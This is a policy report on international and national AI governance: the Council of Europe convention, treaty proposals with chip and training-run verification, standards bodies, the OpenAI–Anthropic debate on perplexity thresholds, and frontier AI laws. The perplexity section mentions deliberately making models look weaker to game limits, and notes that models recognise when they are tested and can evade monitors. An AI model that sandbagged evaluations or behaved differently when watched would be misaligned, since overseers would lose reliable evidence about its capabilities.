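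The Assembly would admit every state and could cover police use of these weapons, which the Geneva talks on the laws of war do not. But the countries most likely to build autonomous drones would not sign. The landmine ban worked without the great powers partly because most armies could do without mines, and because victims and mined fields made violations visible. Violations involving autonomous weapons would be harder to detect because autonomy is mostly software. An investigator who recovers a crashed drone may not be able to tell whether a person approved its last attack.

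A treaty without them could still create a stigma and would give willing states a common rule for what they buy and export. Sponsors don't have to choose yet. They could draft an Assembly resolution by early 2028 and introduce it if the experts deadlock. Russia and the United States both want to keep the subject in the convention, so the prospect of losing control of the text might also make them more flexible.

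### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its members drafted the text over two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, and adopted it in May 2024 (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). It opened for signature that September.

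Parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for oversight and for transparency, for example by identifying AI-generated content. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain, and governments must assess risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though the convention doesn't name any.

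The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's rules and addressing the risks by "other appropriate measures", which could mean leaving existing law unchanged. The convention would therefore probably not affect a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and never releases it.

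The convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The European Parliament backed joining by 455 votes to 101, according to Sud.ua, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Four months later, the EU was still the only party to have ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three required from members. Even if four eligible states ratified this week, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

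Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls this "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for signing a binding treaty before it binds them. Entry into force would also start a regular conference of the parties, which could develop shared expectations about what the vague duties mean. Some governments may prefer to avoid that. A simpler explanation is that ministries and parliaments take a long time to ratify treaties. The EU's ratification changes little inside the EU, which already had a more detailed AI law.

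### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest evidence on whether the convention would matter if it entered into force is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, a health law scholar at York University in Toronto, and colleagues. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs, security, trade and finance. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

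Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties in the other five fields mostly failed to. Hoffman and colleagues compared features of treaty design that negotiators can choose, and found that only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make treaties in those five fields more effective. Where treaties did work, the effect seemed to come more from governments persuading and imitating each other than from slow legal processes.

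The finding deserves some caution, because researchers have measured the effects of very few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, probably those with good data and open controversy. They have little reason to study a postal treaty that everyone obeys. The method compares members with non-members or with their own past, so it will also miss a treaty that changes the behaviour of all states, including those that never joined.

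The result on enforcement has a further weakness, because treaties do not acquire enforcement mechanisms at random. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom set out the suspicion that states promise what they were going to do anyway. Governments might likewise accept sanctions mainly where they expect to comply, in which case the analysis would credit the sanctions with compliance that would have happened without them. Few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, so this part of the analysis rests on few cases.

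The direction is probably still right for AI, given the incentive to cheat in a race.

The Montreal Protocol, the best-known success among environmental treaties, was backed by a trade ban. Neither the Council of Europe's AI convention nor the text on autonomous weapons includes sanctions.

### Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, there is no agreement. Research groups wrote the existing detailed drafts of a treaty.

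The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2022. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

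Training time explains the figure of 16. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned level, while 230 would need 100 days. Inspectors who monitored only giant data centres would miss a cluster of 230.

Verification would have three targets:

- **Chips.** Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and follow each one to its owner.
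- **Data centres.** Large sites draw a great deal of power and give off heat, which satellites and electricity records can reveal. Inspectors could then visit.
- **Training runs.** Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether the snapshots match.

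Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1%, examining 300 chips gives a 95% chance. The more likely detection is, the smaller the penalty needed to deter a violation. But the formula covers only registered chips, not those in undeclared warehouses or those sold before the count began.

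*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is cautiously optimistic about verification. It describes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower protections, so that the failure of one need not defeat the whole system. It also finds that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices required.

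*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests enforcing a treaty by having an international body certify whole countries. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries or to export AI chips to them. This borrows the trade measures that worked in the Montreal Protocol, but it would be much harder to use against the United States or China than against a small country that needs members' markets.

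### Why critics doubt it

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, after two years a training run at a fixed cap would match one that used eight times as much computing power at the start. After four years the factor is 64, and a run at the 10²⁴ limit would outperform GPT-4.

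Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller groups of chips in more places. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban is the weakest part of their plan, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what a few researchers are working on.

Companies and governments also object that inspectors might steal secrets, since rerunning part of a training run means seeing its code and data. Baker and colleagues look for ways to check compliance confidentially, but a military laboratory would probably still refuse inspection. Others worry that a body able to switch off the world's largest computers would itself hold dangerous power.

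The political difficulty is larger than any of these. Scher and colleagues concede that the will for such an agreement doesn't exist. The treaty would have to bind the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, neither of which joined the landmine ban. It would also need inspections as intrusive as those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took 29 years to negotiate and bring into force. American and Chinese talks on warning each other of AI dangers are much more modest, and closer to the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states agreed within months of Chernobyl.

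Governments could start work on verification without a negotiating mandate. In 1976, twenty years before the test-ban treaty opened for signature, a group of scientists began working out how to detect nuclear tests by their seismic waves. The group ran worldwide trials while the diplomats were deadlocked. The monitoring network that grew out of this work has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although the treaty is still not in force. American and Chinese engineers could do similar work for AI by testing chip-monitoring devices in a data centre that neither country minds the other seeing.

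## Writing a technical standard and making it count

Engineers who test monitoring devices in a data centre also have to agree on how to take and read the measurements. Governments usually leave that work to standards bodies. The specifications these bodies write are not binding when published, but some have changed how airlines, banks and countries behave.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC take a standard through six stages. Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. The national bodies that sign up to work on a committee's subject are its participating members, or P-members.

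| Stage | What happens | Approval needed | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee suggests a subject | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, with four or five of them supplying experts | 12-week ballot |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | The group's own agreement | Several months to over a year |
| Committee | National bodies comment and the experts revise, several times if necessary | Consensus, or two-thirds of the P-members voting if that is in doubt | Eight weeks or more per round |
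| Enquiry | All ISO members can vote on the Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members cast a final yes or no vote | The same two thresholds | Two months |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | None | Several weeks |

The whole process usually takes about three years. P-members must vote at the enquiry stage, according to ISO's page on voting. A draft that passes can go straight to publication, and the committee's leaders decide whether a final ballot is needed (ISO, 2020).

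The limit on negative votes can be harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. In early 2010, 56 P-members voted for the draft of ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, and 15 voted against. The draft needed 48 of those 71 votes to reach two-thirds, so it had eight to spare. But if nobody outside the committee had voted, three supporters changing sides would have defeated it, because 18 votes against would have been more than a quarter of 71. No country has a veto, but a fairly small minority can send a draft back for more work.

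The ITU has two procedures for approving its standards, which it calls Recommendations. A study group can approve a purely technical Recommendation about two months after settling the text, provided nobody raises a problem during a four-week last call. If the text has regulatory implications, the ITU first consults governments, and 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. A single state can then block approval by opposing it at the study group's meeting.

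Of the three European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC do most of the work on AI. Their national members vote, with more weight given to large countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute lets companies join and vote directly, but under EU law only the national standards bodies decide on standards that the Commission requests.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the protocols behind email and web traffic, has no national members and doesn't decide by counting votes. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue. The chair of a working group declares "rough consensus" once the group has properly answered the objections, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that 100 people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if nobody has dealt with the five objections. A specification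 also reaches the highest status only after independent teams have built versions that work together. A similar rule would suit AI testing. Two laboratories should get the same result when they apply a draft method to the same model before anyone publishes the method.

### Who sits in the room, and who pays

Employers pay for most experts' time and travel, so the experts who take part tend to be those whose employers expect to gain something. ISO gets its money from members' dues and from selling standards. A copy of its main AI management standard costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a developer but a nuisance for a charity that wants to read ten such standards.

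Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that studies lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, in January 2025. More than half worked for companies or consultancies. That summer the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the group objected that the Commission had not made the standards bodies publish who the members were or whose interests they represented, and that the meeting minutes were not public.

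Some outside groups do take part in standards work, and the EU gives grants for this to organisations representing workers, consumers, small firms and the environment. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details, because ongoing projects are confidential. The finished texts are becoming easier to obtain. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that harmonised standards, the ones written to support EU laws, form part of EU law, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

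### How a voluntary standard gains force

Trade law, domestic law, purchasing, insurance or audits can make a standard hard to ignore. A committee that wants its standard to have an effect should know which of these it is relying on before it starts drafting.

**Trade law.** The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Peru used the agreement to challenge an EU regulation that allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines". A UN food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru won in 2002, so a voluntary standard helped to overturn the EU regulation.

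The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to the AI in a medical scanner but perhaps not to an online chatbot. Its enforcement has also weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which has not functioned since December 2019.

A law can give a standard legal weight. For example, EU law grants a "presumption of conformity" to firms that follow a harmonised standard the Commission has listed.

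**Procurement.** Large buyers can refuse to deal with suppliers that don't meet a standard. Since November 2025 the US Defense Department has been phasing in contracts that require suppliers handling sensitive information to show, in many cases through an outside assessor, that they meet 110 published cybersecurity requirements. A government could do the same with the AI it buys, without passing a law.

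Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 as an electrical testing laboratory in Chicago. Insurers backed it because faulty wiring was causing fires they had to pay for. This approach works when insurers have enough claims to know which precautions reduce losses, but they have almost none for severe AI accidents.

**Audits.** An independent auditor can check whether a firm or government follows a standard, and others then act on the result. Airlines, banks and financial regulators have decades of experience with such audits.

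### Planes, banks and the grey list

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. It has no power to ground airlines, but other governments can restrict them. After its auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai carriers. That December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States didn't restore the rating until 2025.

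IATA, the airlines' trade association, audits individual airlines. In 2024 airlines on its register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, against 1.70 for other airlines. Well-run airlines are more likely to pass an audit, so the gap overstates what the auditing achieves. But everyone can count plane crashes, so IATA could not hide it if audited airlines kept crashing. AI lacks an outcome that everyone can count in this way.

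Banking shows how a standard can spread without legal force and how firms then learn to work around it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, cannot bind anyone. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Britain and the United States had pushed the other members by agreeing a common rule in 1987, which implied that foreign banks in London and New York would have to meet it. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 accord. A committee study in 1999 found that average capital at major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, although investors were also demanding safer banks by then.

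The weights required as much capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one, so a bank could raise its ratio by selling the safe loans and keeping the risky ones. The committee later let large banks use their own models of risk. In 2013 it asked 32 banking groups to assess the same hypothetical loans, and their results differed enough to move a bank with a 10% ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. Lehman Brothers reported a ratio of about 11% for its best-quality capital days before it went bankrupt in 2008.

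The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It reviews each country and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them. The list carries no sanctions, but foreign banks consult it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

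That effect is very large and probably overstated, because countries tend to be listed when other things are going wrong, and a statistical model can only adjust for the problems it has data on. Even an effect a third as large would get a finance minister's attention. But governments under pressure fix what reviewers can most easily see. By the task force's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later, while many still did badly at catching launderers.

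An AI grey list would be technically possible. Reviewers could score each country on whether it tests frontier models and investigates incidents, and cloud providers or chip exporters could treat a poor score as a warning. But the countries that host the leading developers are the ones the rest of the world would find hardest to avoid.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, much as ISO 9001 covers how it manages quality. The organisation must write an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess risks, and assess the likely effects of its systems on people and society. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out, then check its own performance and correct any problems it finds. A private auditor can certify that the organisation meets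 the standard, normally for three years with annual visits.

None of this sets a maximum error rate, tests a model for dangerous capabilities, or requires the organisation to stop at any level of risk. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers and how much risk it accepts, so a cautious hospital and a reckless start-up could both pass. An auditor might find that a developer has a good procedure for approving releases without learning whether the model the developer approved last month was safe.

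This is a reasonable standard for the many firms that have no procedure at all. The certificate is not evidence about a model, though customers can easily mistake it for that. The Europeans did not consider the standard enough for their own law, and CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate one on quality management.

### Europe's late standards

The EU AI Act relied on harmonised standards to spell out its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, more than a year before the law was published. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the committees missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. There was still no standard, although the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

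The EU then postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to apply. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
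|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission listed the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management systems, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with one article of the Act. The other standards were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the type behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

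Many of the companies whose employees sat on the committee stood to benefit from delay. There is no good evidence that they stalled on purpose, and the task was unusually hard, since engineers had never before had to write technical specifications for protecting fundamental rights. The Commission's first proposal for postponing the legal duties would have strengthened the incentive to stall, because the duties would have started only when standards were available or a final deadline arrived. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies now have to comply in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, which gives them a reason to want the standards finished.

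Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gained time. She has a point, because a later date doesn't clarify a vague requirement, but the committees did lack time. The Commission could also more readily use a fallback in the Act, which lets it adopt its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. These carry the same presumption of conformity.

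### The network of testing institutes

A government laboratory can produce a test much faster than an international committee. Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to link their AI institutes, and a formal network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

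The network's most useful work has been running the same tests in several countries. First, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran common tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in method, such as how a tester phrases a prompt or extracts the answer, could change the results. Later rounds added more languages and then AI agents. Standards need this work because without it a committee could publish a test method that gives different results in different countries.

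Members of the international network of AI safety institutes have shifted their priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and in December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". This narrower purpose probably makes it easier for the United States to remain a member. It gives the institutes no right to enter a laboratory, and most still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

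Standards writers also face the problem that tests become less informative as AI models improve. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, warned in a call for research proposals that evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track for the role that policymakers expected them to play. The research group METR estimates how long a software task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that were too difficult for it. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, this estimate could not have settled whether the model exceeded it.

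### Perplexity, and the trouble with a single measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, proposed a measure that should not become obsolete. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

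Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

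Pachocki reported the loss, or log-perplexity, of several models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He favors this measure because it has kept tracking progress since GPT-2, while old benchmarks become useless.

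Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman backed the idea on the company's behalf on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. They did not give a figure for the threshold, set a deadline or say who would judge compliance, as Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) pointed out.

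Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and welcomed the exchange of data, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for doing tasks well, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

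| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Companies normally cheat on benchmarks to look better, but under a limit they would want to look worse, which is much easier. Volkswagen had to write special software to make its diesel cars run cleanly during tests, whereas an AI developer would only need to leave a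 model slightly badly tuned for the test.

Third, a cap on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. It announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard does not require auditors to test the environments. Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour have also been lower for its larger models, at 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5. Kaplan treats those ratings with some caution because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

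OpenAI can fairly answer that it never proposed a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure doesn't reflect later training, so Kaplan's table refutes a slightly cruder proposal than the real one. Loss could still serve as one tripwire among several. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan himself says that loss tends to indicate a minimum level of capability, so a very low loss is a good reason for concern, even though a higher one is no reassurance. The gaming objection is harder to answer, because adding other measurements doesn't help much if a company can deliberately do badly on those too.

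No one can yet compare the loss of one company's model with another's, because each company uses its own test data and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer's tokens average four characters and another's three, and both report a loss of 0.90 per token. Per character, the losses are 0.225 and 0.30, so the first model is a much better predictor. A standards committee could fix this part fairly quickly by requiring results per character on a common hidden text. A neutral institute would hold the text and run the test.

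Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the laboratories. His preferred capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index. Like OpenAI's private code, it is not a common standard, and it is made of benchmarks, which saturate. The auditors are the best part of his proposal, since someone who can see how a model was trained might notice that a company has made the model look weak.

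Computing power, the measure used in earlier treaty proposals, has its own problems. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which some regulation begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, in a comment collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Outsiders can at least observe chips, but they cannot observe a model's loss.

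When no limit depends on a measure, two countries choosing one mainly need to agree, since any shared definition is better than none. Once a limit depends on it, their interests conflict, because the measure decides whose model is stopped first. The companies can't easily agree on a measure among themselves either. After the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's successor) called in September for the industry to slow down, four paying subscribers sued the companies within a week, alleging that they had agreed to restrict the improvement of their products, Infobae reports. An open standards process that includes outsiders would look less like a cartel, and a law would carry even less legal risk.

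### Capture and delay

Critics of standards bodies say that regulated companies write their own rules. The makeup of the committee writing the EU's AI standards supports this criticism, as does the secrecy of its drafts. Defenders usually reply that companies have the expertise, which is true but doesn't explain why the minutes must be private. A better reply is that the companies on a committee are rivals, so a draft that suited one developer's testing methods would meet objections from others whose costs it would raise. But this rivalry protects firms from one another much better than it protects the public, because the firms may well agree on whether a requirement should be demanding at all.

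In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She also encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency. The EU therefore has a check on capture that ISO lacks, since an official with legal powers can refuse to list a weak standard. It is too early to tell how strict that check is, because only one AI standard has been listed.

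Corporate Europe Observatory also worried that JTC 21 was leaning on ISO texts, which fewer academics, charities and small firms help to draft. The European Commission (2025) answered that its request to CEN and CENELEC clearly set out how international work could be used, and required the standards to cover the law's requirements comprehensively. The separate European standard on quality management suggests that the Commission meant this.

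Slowness is the more serious criticism for frontier AI. A three-year procedure that started today would finish in late 2029. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI drafts could be published after a successful enquiry vote, without the final vote. They also let small groups of experts finish the most overdue drafts, which drew complaints from people outside those groups. Faster drafting makes wide participation harder, so a body that has been accused of capture will find it awkward to choose speed.

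Committees can avoid some of this by standardising only what changes slowly. Rules on how to run a test, who holds the hidden data, what an auditor may see and how to report uncertainty would stay useful for years. The threshold that triggers a pause would go out of date sooner, so committees could leave it to a regulator, who could change it within weeks if a new model did something nobody had tested for.

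## Making national law and extending its reach

Legislatures, including the EU's, have written nearly all the enforceable duties on AI developers. They can pass a law without a rival power's consent, and courts and officials already exist to apply it. A regulator can change a threshold within weeks, but only if a statute has given it that power. In late 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found law on frontier safety frameworks in only two jurisdictions, the EU and California. New York and Illinois have since finalised their own laws.

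### How a national duty crosses a border

Governments usually extend their rules to foreign companies by making compliance a condition of selling to their residents. The EU's rules cover anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. This works for a market of 450 million people, but if a country as small as Barbados passed the same law, a developer might stop serving it instead of complying.

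A legislature can also define a law's scope broadly. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it can apply to a French company whose model New Yorkers use.

Export controls let a government whose firms make a scarce product decide which foreigners get it and on what terms. The United States has long used them on advanced chips, and in June 2026 it applied them to finished AI models.

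Copying needs no power over foreigners at all. Legislators elsewhere adopt the text as their own law and enforce it in their own courts.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The EU postponed those requirements because the standards were late. The Act exempts military uses and research on systems not yet released.

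Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, put the number of companies covered at five to 15 worldwide. The rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

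The Act leaves the method of assessing systemic risk to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between October 2024 and July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list, but the Act still binds them if they sell in Europe.

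### From the Seoul pledge to state law

The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul turned up in four legal texts within 26 months.

| Text | Agreed | Applies from | What a covered company must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Framework due February 2025 | Publish a framework | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice | 10 July 2025 | August 2025 | Adopt, follow and update a framework, and give it to the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
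| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 (final version) | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | January 2027, with later dates for some duties | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Auditor and state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

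Lawmakers left out the pledge's strongest promise, which was to drop a model altogether if the company could not keep its risks tolerable. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has each company judge by its own criteria whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. California requires a company to describe how it identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, but not to name a level of danger at which it would stop. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

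California requires large developers to write, implement and comply with a framework, and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that ignores a stopping point in its framework breaks the law. But it can delete the stopping point if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because compliance is mandatory, precise promises carry more legal risk for a company than vague ones.

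In Europe, officials see more of a company's framework than they do in California, but the public sees less. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days after the company approves it. The European public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Californians can read the framework itself, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

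Unlike the others, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit results, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of California's bill required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

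### Did the summit cause the laws?

The Seoul commitments do poorly on the third check of the influence test, whether the change was already under way, although the dates are consistent with a pledge becoming law. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and the Seoul text drew on them. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments came out, so the Act's duties on systemic risk cannot have come from the summit. California's SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, was introduced in the state senate in February 2024.

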